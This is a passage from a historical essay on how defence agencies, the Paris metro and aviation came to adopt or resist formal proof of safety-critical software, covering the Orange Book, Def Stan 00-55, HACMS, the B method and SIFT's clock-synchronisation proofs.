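The Orange Book expected makers to start with the lower classes and work up. Staff at the centre called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". But by 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and Honeywell's SCOMP, had reached B2 or above. Wikipedia's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* names three A1 products: SCOMP, GEMSOS and a Boeing network server.

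Digital Equipment, then one of the largest computer makers, spent much of the 1980s building a security kernel for its VAX machines. The kernel ran several operating systems on one computer and kept them apart, so that each could handle data of a different secrecy level. It worked well enough for Digital's engineers to do much of their development on it, but Digital cancelled it in 1990, before it had an A1 rating. According to Lipner, who worked at Digital and had reviewed drafts of the Orange Book, the company cancelled it because too few customers wanted it. Export controls on the most secure systems shrank the market further. IBM had built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system, but gave it to a consulting company instead of continuing to market it.

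The government had made its criteria compulsory for evaluating systems, but this didn't oblige anyone to buy from the top classes. A rating didn't authorise a system for use either. A designated official decided how much security each installation needed.

Users also had reason to avoid the higher classes, because the two rules made systems awkward to use. An officer logged in at the secret level could read an unclassified message but could not send an unclassified reply. The Naval Research Laboratory tried a military message system based on these rules and found it almost unusable. Designers could exempt certain "trusted processes" from the second rule, but the proof that data never flows downwards does not hold for those processes.

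Vendors found the evaluations hard to predict even in the classes that required no proof. A draft had given IBM's security product RACF as an example of class C2, but evaluators rated it C1 in 1984. An entry in an online forum for vendors and evaluators defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

In the late 1980s the centre changed its aim and adopted the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. This worked, and soon it was hard to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. But C2 involved no formal specification or proof. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good, because the government was too small a customer to change how vendors built products. Having worked for a vendor, he may be a little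 hard on the evaluators, but the fact that there were only four A1 evaluations in fifteen years supports his view of the market.

### Britain prescribes the method

The Ministry of Defence in London took the more direct approach of setting out how its contractors must write software. In April 1989 a minister told Parliament that the ministry had not yet issued its draft standard, 00-55, for comment, and that consultation would settle how far formal methods would be mandatory (Hansard, 1989). The draft came out later that year. Tierney (1991), in *The Evolution of Def Stan 00-55 and 00-56*, calls its release controversial and attributes most of the controversy to the central place the draft gave formal methods.

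Peter Amey of the software company Praxis attended a launch event at Malvern, where VIPER had been designed. In *Dear Sir, Yours faithfully* (Amey, 2004), he recalls industry representatives queuing up to explain that the standard wouldn't work, couldn't be made to work and shouldn't be tried, without proposing an alternative. Amey blames the "guru effect", in which managers ask their best programmers whether to adopt a new method, though those programmers owe their standing to their skill with the old one.

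Praxis sold formal development, so Amey was not neutral, and the objectors had better reasons than he acknowledges. Leonor Barroca and John McDermid of the University of York, who favoured formal methods and thought them "both over-sold and under-used", wrote soon afterwards that formally verifying a program was very expensive. The main examples outside universities came from American security work, which proceeded at two to six verified lines a day. At that pace, a program of 10,000 lines would take one person between eight and 23 years.

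The ministry issued the standard on 5 April 1991 with "Interim" in its title. It kept the requirement for a formal specification but gave contractors some choice about proof. They had to supply "formal arguments", which could be either formal proofs in the logician's sense or rigorous arguments of the kind mathematicians publish. In its guidance, the ministry warned that a rigorous argument was no substitute for a formal proof, but accepted it because formal proofs would take so much of skilled people's time. Barroca and McDermid agreed that rigorous arguments gave much of the benefit at a much lower cost.

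A companion standard, 00-56, limited how much software had to meet these requirements. *Safety Management* (Geary, 1991) explains the reasoning from the ministry's side. Analysts began with the whole system, worked out which failures could cause accidents, and traced these down to particular components. Contractors then had to apply 00-55 only to the software found to be safety-critical. The ministry tried the first draft on real projects and learned that contractors could seldom quote a fixed price for the analysis, because they had little experience of it and the amount of work depended on how well the designers had documented their system.

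Geary also describes a difficulty peculiar to weapons. A civil system can usually be made safe by stopping it, but if a ship's last defence against incoming missiles stops, the crew may die. The 1991 version of 00-56 therefore let analysts weigh the danger from a weapon against the danger of not having it. Specifications have to address both dangers, because a gun that never fires would provably meet the requirement "never fires at a friendly aircraft" but leave the ship undefended.

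Amey cites SHOLIS, a system that advises whether a helicopter can safely land on a ship, as evidence that contractors could follow the interim standard without exorbitant cost. A single project can show that a standard is workable without showing that most contractors would have managed to follow it.

The second issue, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), replaced the interim issue on 1 August 1997. Its title changed from "safety critical" to "safety related", which widened its scope. A new section covered software of different integrity levels, so the requirements could vary with the danger.

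### From methods to arguments

In December 2004 the ministry issued an interim version of 00-56 that no longer prescribed particular methods. Suppliers now had to produce a safety case, the ministry's term for an assurance case. The June 2007 version, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Ministry of Defence, 2007), clarified the text and dropped the interim label. Suppliers could still offer a proof as evidence, but they could also offer test results, service records or static analysis findings, provided the argument as a whole was convincing. This made it much easier to use commercial components, whose makers had rarely written a formal specification.

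The ministry declared 00-55 obsolete on 29 April 2005 and kept it only for maintaining equipment already in service. It expected 00-56 to provide guidance on software. According to *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014), that guidance "proved elusive" despite several attempts, and 00-55 remained one of the most frequently downloaded defence standards. People who had to buy or write software evidently still wanted to know what would be sufficient. The ministry reissued the standard in December 2014 with a new title that referred to "programmable elements", but without its explicit requirement for formal methods.

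There was a sound reason for replacing the requirement for proof with one for a safety case, so the change need not be read as a defeat for proof. Developers can satisfy a rule that prescribes a method by proving the wrong property, whereas in a safety case they have to explain why the property matters for safety. However, somebody must judge each argument on its merits, and a weak argument is easier to pass off as adequate than a missing proof.

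### Parnas and missile defence

While the Orange Book was in force, the Pentagon was also planning software for which nobody could have written a specification. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a defence against nuclear missiles that would use sensors and weapons in space. David Parnas, later the regulator's consultant at Darlington, joined a panel that advised on the project's computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and explained why in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

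Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to it in general, but he argued that nobody would ever have good reason to trust this system. Its programs would have to tell warheads from decoys, but the Soviet Union would design both and try to make them look alike. The designers therefore could not know what the software had to recognise, so they had nothing to prove it against.

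Testing would not help, because no test could imitate a full nuclear attack. Military software usually becomes reliable in service, as users report faults and programmers correct them, but this system would first be used in a battle lasting perhaps half an hour. Parnas also pointed out that the programs people had proved correct were far smaller. The proofs assumed that the computers kept working, but in this war the enemy would be destroying them, and he knew of no way to prove a program correct when hardware might fail in unknown ways.

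A panel of the initiative's supporters, the Eastport Study Group, replied in December 1985 that the problem came from assuming one huge, tightly connected program. If each battle station fought mostly on its own, engineers could build and test the stations separately. This partly answers the objection about size. But engineers still wouldn't know what the decoys would look like, and stations that exchanged no information would waste shots on the same targets. No one built the system, so the prediction was never tested.

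In January 1989, less than four years after resigning, Parnas proposed the mathematical inspection at Darlington. The two positions are consistent because no adversary was trying to deceive the reactor's shutdown system, and nuclear engineers could write down in tables exactly when it had to act.

### Attacking a proved helicopter

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later funded proofs without requiring anyone to buy them. Its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme ran from 2012 to 2017, and the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher was its first manager. The programme aimed to protect vehicles from hackers, and used a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot.

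The researchers avoided Parnas's problem by choosing properties that they could write down. For the quadcopter there were four:

- the software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't;
- it ignores malformed messages;
- it ignores messages that lack proper authentication;
- every valid message that the radio receives reaches the motor controller.

Nobody proved that the quadcopter would fly well. These properties also do not rule out jamming, because the last one covers only messages that the radio has already received.

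The team got much of the first property from its choice of programming language. Engineers at the company Galois wrote the flight software in a new language, Ivory, which rejects programs that could misuse memory and translates the rest into C. Other researchers built a formal model of how the system's parts fitted together and used it to derive properties of the whole vehicle from those of the parts.

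A red team of professional attackers had taken over the original quadcopter. After the new version had been in development for eighteen months, DARPA gave the team six weeks and all the source code, and they found no security flaws.

The Little Bird was a harder case, because Boeing could not rewrite everything in it. The engineers rebuilt its mission computer on the proved seL4 kernel, which kept the programs in separate compartments. One compartment ran ordinary Linux software for the camera. DARPA gave the red team full control of that compartment and asked them to break out of it. They could crash the camera software, but could not reach the rest of the computer or disturb the flight.

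In 2017 the helicopter flew near Mesa, Arizona, while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. A safety pilot was on board but did not touch the controls. Klein and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) that the attacks compromised some subsystems but not the safe operation of the aircraft.

Major Schell's doubts about failed break-ins apply here too. This result is stronger evidence than most, because the same kind of attack had succeeded before and the proofs gave a reason to expect it to fail this time. But the new vehicles also had better encryption and a better division into compartments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from those changes and how much from proving that they worked.

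### Ordinary engineers and 160,000 warnings

HACMS had relied on specialists, and DARPA's later programmes tried to do without them. Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, which began in 2018, built tools for designing security into a system from the requirements stage onwards. Automated Rapid Certification of Software, which began in 2019, was meant to help evaluators assemble and judge assurance evidence. The current programme, PROVERS, aims to fit formal tools into normal development so that engineers can use them without intensive training.

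As part of PROVERS, a team at BAE Systems tried such tools on electronic-warfare software, which detects and disrupts an enemy's radar and radio signals. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports what the engineers thought of them. The software was safety-critical, written in C++, and already in use. The engineers said at the outset that they had little interest in tools that required a new specification language, which ruled out proof assistants. Model checking was also impractical, because most of the system had no model and the team could not find a tool to generate one from C++.

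The team examined tools in which a programmer adds preconditions, postconditions and invariants to the code. In one trial, they tried to prove with Frama-Clang that a five-line function that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9 returns an answer greater than zero. This needed seven lines of annotation, including an invariant and a quantity that changes on every pass to show that the loop ends. Hoare's division proof has the same ingredients. The engineers found it frustrating to have to add annotations to show that a loop from 0 to 9 finishes.

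A more basic problem was that their documented requirements described the whole system, while the requirements for individual functions were scattered through an issue tracker. Someone would have had to work out what a function was supposed to do before anyone could prove it correct.

The engineers preferred static analysers, which needed no annotations. Together, the analysers produced more than 160,000 warnings, some of them false. About 40,000 concerned library code that the team had not written. The tools' results also differed. On a short decoding program with several known bugs, two tools reported nothing, one gave a single warning, another gave three, and IKOS, the most thorough, gave 17. But IKOS missed a memory leak that the tool with three warnings found.

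The report describes one team's experience, and part of it is already dated. Li and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could write the annotations, and AI agents have since produced far harder proofs, such as the one for the xv6 kernel. An agent could write the seven lines for the loop in moments. It could also propose a specification for each undocumented function, but it would have to infer this from the code, including any mistakes, so an engineer would still need to decide whether the code did what it should.

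### When the rule-maker is also the customer

The two ministries had less power over their suppliers than the Canadian nuclear regulator had over Ontario Hydro. When the regulator withheld Darlington's licence, the company bore the cost of the delay. A defence ministry that refuses a system because it lacks a proof has to go without it, and the official deciding often has a delivery date to meet.

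Both sets of rules allowed exceptions. American officials could approve a computer from a lower class, and British contractors could offer a rigorous argument in place of a formal proof. Each exception was reasonable, but together they meant that a company could spend years on a proof and then lose the sale to a competitor without one. Digital foresaw roughly this in 1990. The one rule that clearly changed what vendors sold, C2 by '92, required features that they could add to their existing products.

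The mandates did leave a few proved designs in service and people who had learned how to produce them. HACMS achieved a better technical result with no mandate, but a research programme can't make anyone buy its results. The Orange Book was meant to bring high-security systems to market, but Lipner could find only one of them still on sale in 2014, an updated version of SCOMP.

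## Why did urban railways adopt proof?

RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, had more success than either defence ministry in getting suppliers to prove their software. It began with line A of the RER, the suburban network, then the most overloaded line in Paris. RATP wanted to run a train every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which would carry 25% more passengers and avoid the need to build another line. A system called SACEM made this possible. It compares each train's speed and position with a safety curve that depends on the train ahead, and applies the emergency brake if the train goes outside the curve. SACEM entered service in 1988 and reached the two-minute interval in May 1989. It was the first French railway system in which software had a safety-critical role.

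SACEM's designers protected it against hardware faults with a special processor that uses arithmetic codes to ensure that the program runs exactly as written. But as the magazine Le Rail (2021) points out, such a processor does not protect against design errors, because it also runs an incorrect program exactly as written.

The supplier seems to have been the first to propose using proof. Pierre Chapront of GEC Alsthom, which led the consortium that built SACEM, told Craigen and colleagues that he had worried about the amount of new software and knew that nobody could test it exhaustively. Around 1980 he started reading the research literature and came across Hoare's method. Engineers wrote preconditions and postconditions for each procedure by hand, and eventually proved 132 procedures. The verified code was about 9,000 lines long.

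RATP saw that an engineer who writes a postcondition by reading the code may copy a mistake from the code into the postcondition, and the proof will then succeed. RATP therefore wanted a second specification, written from the system's functions downwards. A team of ten wrote it in a new notation called B and found 15 to 20 differences between the postconditions it implied and the original ones. Dehbonei and Mejia, two GEC Alsthom engineers, judged the new postconditions more complete (*Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, 1994).

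RATP's engineers later reported that the exercise had exposed more than ten unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before the full service began (Blanc and Ordioni, 2019, *HLL Tutorial by RATP*). Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, adds that test campaigns had missed these bugs, and that nobody had detected any unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation since. RATP had been somewhat sceptical of proof at first, but changed its mind because of SACEM. However, proof and respecification took 54% of the validation effort, and the consortium saved nothing on testing.

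### Two trains and one piece of track

Before devising B, Jean-Raymond Abrial started Z, a notation for describing what a system should do. B also covers the steps from that description to a working program. In an invented example of these steps, two trains, red and blue, share a line divided into sections and must never hold the same section at the same time.

The developer starts with an abstract machine, a module that contains some variables and the operations that may change them. Here the variables are two sets, the sections that each train holds. In slightly simplified notation:

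```
VARIABLES   red, blue
INVARIANT   red ∩ blue = ∅
OPERATION   claim_red(s) =
    IF s ∉ blue THEN red := red ∪ {s},  ok := TRUE
    ELSE ok := FALSE
```

The invariant states that the two sets have no section in common. The operation gives section s to the red train unless the blue train holds it, and reports whether it did so. A tool then generates the proof obligations. The main one is that the operation preserves the invariant:

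if red ∩ blue = ∅ and s ∉ blue, then (red ∪ {s}) ∩ blue = ∅

This is true because the only new member of red is s, and s is not in blue. If the developer had left out the test, the obligation would lack the condition s ∉ blue, and no prover could complete the proof. Dehbonei and Mejia treat a failed proof as a sign of a possible error.

Ordinary programming languages do not usually have sets, so the next step is a refinement. The developer replaces both sets with an array called holder, which has one entry per section: RED, BLUE or NONE. A linking invariant connects the two versions: red is the set of sections whose entry is RED, and blue is the set whose entry is BLUE. The new operation is simple enough for a tool to translate into Ada:

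```
if holder(s) /= BLUE then
    holder(s) := RED;  ok := TRUE;
else
    ok := FALSE;
end if;
```

The developer must also prove the refinement, by showing that the linking invariant still holds after both versions of the operation have run and that both give the same answer. This proof is needed even though an array entry can hold only one value and so can never show two trains in one section. Suppose the developer had written holder(s) := RED with no test. When the red train claimed a section that the blue train held, the program would overwrite BLUE with RED and lose its record of the blue train. The refinement proof would fail, because s would still be in the abstract set blue.

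Real models have the same form. One of Dehbonei and Mejia's invariants requires the emergency brake to be on whenever the speed exceeds the maximum allowed. Atelier B's *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) shows that the engineers working on the Roissy airport shuttle began with a set of occupied blocks of track and refined it to an array with a true-or-false entry for each block.

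### From line 14 to New York

In 1993 RATP paid to turn the early B tools into an industrial product, Atelier B. Two years later it required Matra Transport, since taken over by Siemens, to use B for the safety software of line 14, the network's first fully automatic line. The line opened in October 1998. Siemens then used B at Roissy and on New York's Canarsie line. The figures for line 14 and Roissy come from ter Beek and colleagues. The Canarsie figures are sums of numbers in a Siemens presentation by Dollé (2007), *B in Large-Scale Projects*.

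| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle | Canarsie line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered service | 1998 | 2007 | 2006 |
| Lines of B | over 115,000 | 183,000 | about 273,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 | about 82,500 |
| Writing of the detailed model | By hand | Mostly automatic | Partly automatic |

On line 14, provers handled more than 90% of the proof obligations automatically, and people had to work on 8.1%, or about 2,250. At Roissy, the manual share was 3.3%, or about 1,400, although the model was much larger. Neither project ran unit tests on the safety-critical components. A unit test checks one procedure on chosen inputs, and the proofs had already covered every input. The engineers still tested the components together and the system as a whole.

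Automatic refinement explains much of the growth in size. At Roissy, tools generated 64% of the B model by applying standard rules, such as turning a set into an array. The resulting code was about 10% less efficient, which Siemens accepted because automatic refinement greatly reduced development costs. Proof took a little over a quarter of the total effort. Engineers also spent a good deal of time asking questions about the specification documents, which were written in ordinary language.

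Engineers at Roissy also helped the provers by adding 290 proof rules. A false rule could have let a prover accept a false obligation, so the rules were checked too. A separate prover confirmed 243 of them, and people checked the other 47 partly or wholly by hand. When Siemens later used B on Paris's line 1, RATP hired CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, to check the added rules and rerun the proofs.

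Canarsie was harder than line 14, partly because the line was already in use and trains with the new equipment had to share the track with trains that lacked it. Even so, *B in Large-Scale Projects* (Essamé and Dollé, 2006) concluded from Siemens's experience that B was cheaper than conventional methods over the whole process from specification to validation.

Nearly everyone who makes these claims has an interest in them. Essamé and Dollé worked for the supplier. Bonvoisin, who reports that line 14's software never needed any modification after it entered service, worked for the customer that had insisted on B. One of ter Beek's co-authors works for CLEARSY. The claims about operation are easier to believe, since a serious fault on a busy driverless metro would be hard to hide. The claim about cost is weaker, because nobody built the same system twice to compare.

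The sizes are also inexact. CLEARSY's *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* gives 256,653 lines of B and 62,056 proofs for only one of the two kinds of computer on the Roissy shuttle. CLEARSY's line count includes comments, but this does not explain the additional proofs.

### What the program cannot see

The invented example needs a second operation, for giving a section back:

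release_red(s) = red := red − {s}

Releasing a section preserves the invariant, since taking a section away from one train cannot make the two sets overlap. But if the red train is still standing in the section when the program releases it, the blue train can claim the section and run into the red train. Every proof would still be valid, because the invariant concerns only the program's records.

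Event-B, an extension of the B method, lets engineers model the whole system, including the trains. In the example, they would add a variable at_red for the sections the red train really occupies, and an invariant that at_red is always a subset of red. The release operation then preserves the invariants only if s is not in at_red. A trackside computer can't measure this directly, so it relies on a detector. The proof therefore works only if the engineers add the assumption that the detector reports a section clear only after the whole train has left it. Someone can then check whether the detectors on that line behave this way.

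CLEARSY did this for New York's Flushing line, proving that trains would not collide, exceed their speed limits or cross unlocked switches. The work revealed assumptions about the subsystems and their interfaces, which CLEARSY could pass on to the people responsible. CLEARSY reused large parts of the models for a second New York project with a different interlocking. Alstom used Event-B on its URBALIS 400 train-control system for a related reason. Alstom's B proofs showed that the software met its specification, but not that the specified algorithms would keep trains apart. The Event-B models linked the trains' actual positions to the protected zones that the software calculated around them.

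RATP also wanted to buy interchangeable parts for its Octys system from different suppliers. Bonvoisin explains that this made it very hard to be sure that the safety argument for the whole system was complete. RATP launched an Event-B project in 2016 to solve this problem.

A train-control program can also go wrong because of its data. Suppliers write one general program and give it a file for each line, with the track layout, speed limits and routes. A proof can cover every layout that meets certain conditions, such as each switch belonging to only one section. Someone then has to check that the real layout meets them. RATP used to write a special checking program for each line, which was expensive to maintain. Its later tool, OVADO, reads conditions written in the B language and checks the data against them, so engineers can change a condition without rewriting the tool.

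Siemens tried a similar approach with the model checker ProB. In one early test, engineers planted three errors in a set of data. ProB found all three, along with a real defect that manual review had missed.

### Searching a station

An interlocking controls the switches and signals in an area such as a station. Before it lets a train proceed, it sets the switches along the route, locks them and keeps other trains off the route. Engineers usually write the rules as a table that lists, for each route, the required position of each switch and the other routes that conflict with it. Because the rules have a finite number of true-or-false conditions, they are well suited to model checking, which researchers began to apply to interlockings in the 1990s.

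Early model checkers could handle only small rail networks or parts of larger ones, because the number of possible states grows too quickly with the size of the network. A station with 100 track sections, each either free or occupied, has 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, not counting the switches and signals. Checking them one by one at a billion states a second would take about 40 trillion years.

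Most interlocking rules are local, which makes them easier to check. Whether two signals at the north end can show green together rarely depends on a switch at the south end, so a tool can leave that switch out of the model. Engineers can also divide a network into smaller ones and check each separately.

The other main advance was proving properties by induction, which avoids visiting the states at all. As Hoare did with his loop invariant, a tool can show that a property holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To search for a step that breaks the property, it can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true.

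The method sometimes fails on a property that is true. Blanc and Ordioni use the example of a counter that runs from 0 to 10 and then starts again at 0. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 12. The solver will return 11 as a counterexample, because the property allows 11 and the next number is 12, even though the counter never gets to 11. The engineer can first prove a lemma that the counter never exceeds 10. Alternatively, the tool can use a stronger form of the method, called k-induction, and assume that the property has held for two steps in a row. This removes the counterexample, because no number leads to 11.

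RATP and the Swedish company Prover Technology developed a tool of this kind and first used it alongside ordinary testing on line 3bis in 2009. RATP then adopted it for the interlockings on lines 1, 4, 8 and 12. Ter Beek and colleagues report that Alstom, Siemens and the French national railway, SNCF, now also routinely use model checking on interlockings.

### Recommended, but not required

Accounts differ on whether European standards require railways to use formal methods. The first edition of EN 50128, the standard for railway control software, appeared in 2001. Ter Beek and colleagues, in their history, describe formal methods as "mandatory" for the most critical software under that edition in one passage and as "strongly recommended" in another.

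EN 50128 does not require formal methods, but it marks them as "highly recommended" for levels 3 and 4, the top two of its five safety integrity levels. AdaCore's *CENELEC EN 50128* explains that this grade is weaker than "mandatory" because developers may use a different technique if they give their reasons. Bonvoisin, who dealt with suppliers under the standard, confirms that it allowed them to rely entirely on tests.

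The successor, EN 50716, came out in 2023. According to MathWorks, which sells modelling software, it extends the "highly recommended" grade to all safety integrity levels. The grade is no more compulsory than before. National bodies have been phasing out the old standard, and ÚNMS SR's *Dráhové aplikácie Požiadavky na vývoj softvéru* (2024) set 30 October 2026 as its cancellation date in Slovakia. EVS's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would clarify the guidance on AI without changing the technical requirements.

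RATP therefore could not cite the standard to justify requiring proof, and European procurement law further limited what it could demand. In the early 2000s only two suppliers, Siemens and Alstom, used B, so requiring it would have shut out their competitors. RATP's tender documents instead asked for B or a method of equivalent proving power. Blanc and Ordioni say that RATP had to drop even this clause. Some of the other suppliers chose methods that included precise models but no proof.

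RATP responded by doing the proofs itself. In 2010 it began using a method called PERF, in which its engineers translate a supplier's finished code into a common language and use SAT solvers to check safety properties. Bonvoisin reports that every use of PERF had revealed unsafe bugs that the supplier's validation had missed. The first use on a project costs about as much as conventional checking, but later changes are much cheaper to check because the tools are automatic. This is PERF's main economic advantage, whereas at Darlington any change would have meant repeating the whole inspection by hand. Replacing validation tests with proof also cut the overall validation workload by roughly 25%.

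### What railways had that others lacked

RATP's insistence is the explanation with the most direct evidence. Its supplier used B while RATP could require it, but some suppliers did without proof once RATP no longer could. RATP was buying a system for its own line, whereas the American officials behind the Orange Book could rate a product but not promise a sale. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, credits the early uptake of B in rail to the difficult experience with SACEM and to heavy investment by RATP, SNCF and the French transport research institute INRETS. RATP also trained its own staff to read formal specifications and set up a laboratory to assess safety-critical software.

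Reuse probably explains why Siemens went on to use B for all the safety-critical software in its train-control systems, including those for customers who had not asked for it. A company that sells the same product many times can spread the cost of tools, proof rules and trained staff over all the sales. By 2007 Siemens had installed such systems in Mexico, Hong Kong, Caracas and San Juan, among other places. When New York awarded the $135 million Canarsie contract in 1999, METRO Magazine's *New York Awards Communications-Based Train Control Contract* (1999) reported that the technology came from line 14. Alstom's URBALIS 400 now runs on more than 100 lines.

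Stopping also puts a train in a safe state. This keeps the safety specification short, since the emergency brake can deal with almost anything unexpected. It also lets engineers leave much of the software unproved. In Siemens's systems, the code that commands the emergency brake is written in B, while the code that commands the motor and the ordinary brakes is not. A fault in the unproved part may delay passengers, but the proved part should still stop the train in time. Weapons designers could not divide their software so easily, because a ship's defences cannot stop safely.

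The evidence that stable requirements encouraged adoption is more mixed. The basic rules are old. The first mechanical interlockings date from 1843, and the ban on two trains in one section has remained through every change in the technology used to enforce it. But the details of SACEM were far from settled. Chapront said that the engineers did not really know what to specify at first and learned as they went along. RATP's team had the most trouble specifying what should happen when part of the system had failed. Stable safety rules probably helped more with later lines than with the first one.

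The type of software also mattered. Dehbonei and Mejia noted in 1994 that all their B programs ran one step at a time, in a fixed order, and that they didn't know whether B would suit other kinds. On SACEM, B could not handle real-time constraints, so engineers checked those by simulation. The Roissy engineers recommended B for logical software without floating-point numbers, the usual way of computing with fractions. Train protection fits that description, but much other software does not.

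Ter Beek and colleagues report that industry outside the railways now uses B less for developing software, and they attribute this to the need for experts and the cost of proving every obligation. Even in rail, formal methods are still not in general use, according to ter Beek, Fantechi and Gnesi (2025) in *Formal Methods for Industrial Critical Systems*. But the use of B for data validation, in which engineers check the files for a particular line and do not have to prove a program, has grown rapidly over the past decade.

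## How did aviation come to accept proof as certification evidence?

An airliner, unlike a train, cannot stop when its equipment fails. NASA expected future airliners to be so unstable that a pilot could not take over from a failed flight computer. From 1972 it sponsored research on computers that keep working after some of their parts fail. One of these was SIFT (Software Implemented Fault Tolerance), from SRI International. The paper *SIFT*, by Wensley, Goldberg and colleagues, describes a project that covered the hardware, the software and a formal verification of the whole.

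SIFT had five to eight identical processors, each with its own clock and memory. At least three of them ran each task, and the system used the majority result. Voting protects against broken hardware, but every processor ran the same software, so a mistake in the code that organised the voting could make them all fail at once. NASA wanted no more than one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. No test could confirm that rate, so NASA also paid SRI to work on a proof.

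### What SIFT's proof left out

In July 1983 NASA brought about 20 researchers to Atlanta to examine the proof, choosing both supporters and sceptics. Richard De Millo hosted the meeting and Richard Lipton sat on the panel. They had co-written a paper against program proof four years earlier.

SRI had written a series of specifications, from a short abstract one down to preconditions and postconditions for each Pascal procedure. It had reported a proof "all the way from the most abstract specification to the PASCAL program", except for the part that reassigns work after a failure. According to NASA's *Peer Review of a Formal Verification/Design Proof Methodology* (1985), the panel found that much less had been proved.

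| Part of the system | What SRI had done |
|---|---|
| Design, down to the preconditions and postconditions | Proved in part; SRI found a further gap after the meeting |
| Pascal code | Worked on a tidied version, not the one that ran |
| Assembly code | Made little progress |
| Compiler and processors | Assumed they were correct |
| Timing and failure rates | Left them out |
| Flight-control programs | Left them to whoever wrote them |

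The panel agreed that SRI's claims were "strongly misleading". SRI had said the top specification was simple enough to check by reading, but the experts needed a day and a half to understand it. Three axioms for ordinary mathematical ideas turned out to be inconsistent or wrong. One panellist compared trusting a verified system to leaving lifeboats off an "unsinkable" ship, the same idea as the Titanic effect.

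The work had still improved the computer. SRI had found four design faults in how SIFT handled unusual failures, and could not think of any test that would have exposed them. SRI also told the panel that even a finished proof could not show that SIFT was reliable, although it had promised in one of its papers to "demonstrate rigorously" that it was. Four years later, Charter made similar promises when it advertised VIPER.

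### Four clocks and four faulty lemmas

Voting works only if the processors use the same data and vote at the same time. *Formal Verification of Algorithms for Critical Systems* (Rushby and von Henke, 1993) describes the AFTI-F16, an experimental fighter whose three flight computers did not synchronise their clocks. The computers read the sensors at slightly different moments and sometimes reached different decisions. On the 44th test flight, each computer concluded that the other two had failed, although no hardware had broken. The aircraft flew home on one of them.

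Synchronising clocks is difficult because a broken clock can show different times to different observers. Suppose clock A reads 2:00 and clock C reads 2:01, while broken clock B shows 1:58 to A and 2:03 to C. If A and C are each reset to the average of their own reading and the two they receive, A moves back 20 seconds and C moves forward 20. The gap between the two working clocks grows from 60 seconds to 100.

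As part of the SIFT work, Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith devised an algorithm that prevents this. Each processor measures how far every clock differs from its own, counts any difference above a fixed limit as zero, and adjusts its clock by the average. In the table, a fourth clock, D, works properly and reads 2:00:30, and the limit is 90 seconds.

| Situation | Change to A (seconds) | Change to C (seconds) | New gap |
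|---|---|---|---|
| Three clocks, no limit | (0 + 60 − 120)/3 = −20 | (0 − 60 + 120)/3 = +20 | 100 |
| Four clocks, B as before | (0 + 60 + 30 + 0)/4 = +22.5 | (0 − 60 − 30 + 0)/4 = −22.5 | 15 |
| Four clocks, B just inside the limit | (0 + 60 + 30 − 90)/4 = 0 | (0 − 60 − 30 + 90)/4 = 0 | 60 |

Even at its worst, B can no longer drive A and C further apart. Suppose m of n clocks are broken, the good ones start at most δ apart, and the limit is Δ. Leaving aside drift and reading errors, the new gap between good clocks is at most m(δ + 2Δ)/n. This bound stays within δ only if δ is at least 2mΔ/(n − m), which is 60 seconds here. Δ must also be larger than δ, or good clocks would ignore one another's readings. Both conditions can hold only if n is more than 3m, so a system needs at least four clocks to tolerate one broken one.

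A full proof must also allow for clocks that drift, readings that are slightly off, and processors that adjust at different moments. Lamport and Melliar-Smith published one with five lemmas (intermediate results). Rushby and von Henke wanted to build the algorithm into a real system, studied the proof for several days, and could not convince themselves of every detail. In 1988 they began checking it by machine.

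Four of the five lemmas were false or otherwise flawed. Some lacked a condition or stated it too loosely, and two contained misprints. The main argument, an induction, was also wrong. It was supposed to show that if the good clocks are less than δ apart in one period, they are less than δ apart in the next, but it showed only that they are *approximately* less than δ apart. A tiny excess in each period could add up over thousands of periods.

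The algorithm survived, but in *Formal Verification of the Interactive Convergence Clock Synchronization Algorithm*, Rushby and von Henke (1989) had to change its assumptions and the constraints on its settings. Hardware designers use those assumptions to determine how accurately one processor must read another's clock, so anyone who had built to the published version would have relied on an unproved guarantee. Although the original was unusually precise, Rushby and von Henke knew of no earlier reader who had noticed the flaws, which were the kind that De Millo and Lipton had trusted readers to catch.

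In 1983 SRI told the Atlanta panel that SIFT's 35 lines of clock code were probably beyond any mechanical verifier. The first machine-checked proof, five years later, covered the algorithm but not the code, and took little more than a person-month. The check missed a flaw in Rushby and von Henke's original definition of a good clock. Bill Young, who repeated the proof with another tool, pointed out that the definition was impossible to satisfy if the clocks kept perfect time.

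### What certifiers ask for

From 1992, aircraft software developers worked to the standard DO-178B. It listed objectives for each stage of development, and companies chose their own process for meeting them. Its integrity levels ran from E, the least strict, to A. Developers turned the requirements for an aircraft system into high-level requirements for its software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to code from, then source code and finally an executable program. They had to verify the result of each stage against the one before. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* that DO-178B recognised reviews, analyses and tests as verification methods, and relied on tests for the executable program.

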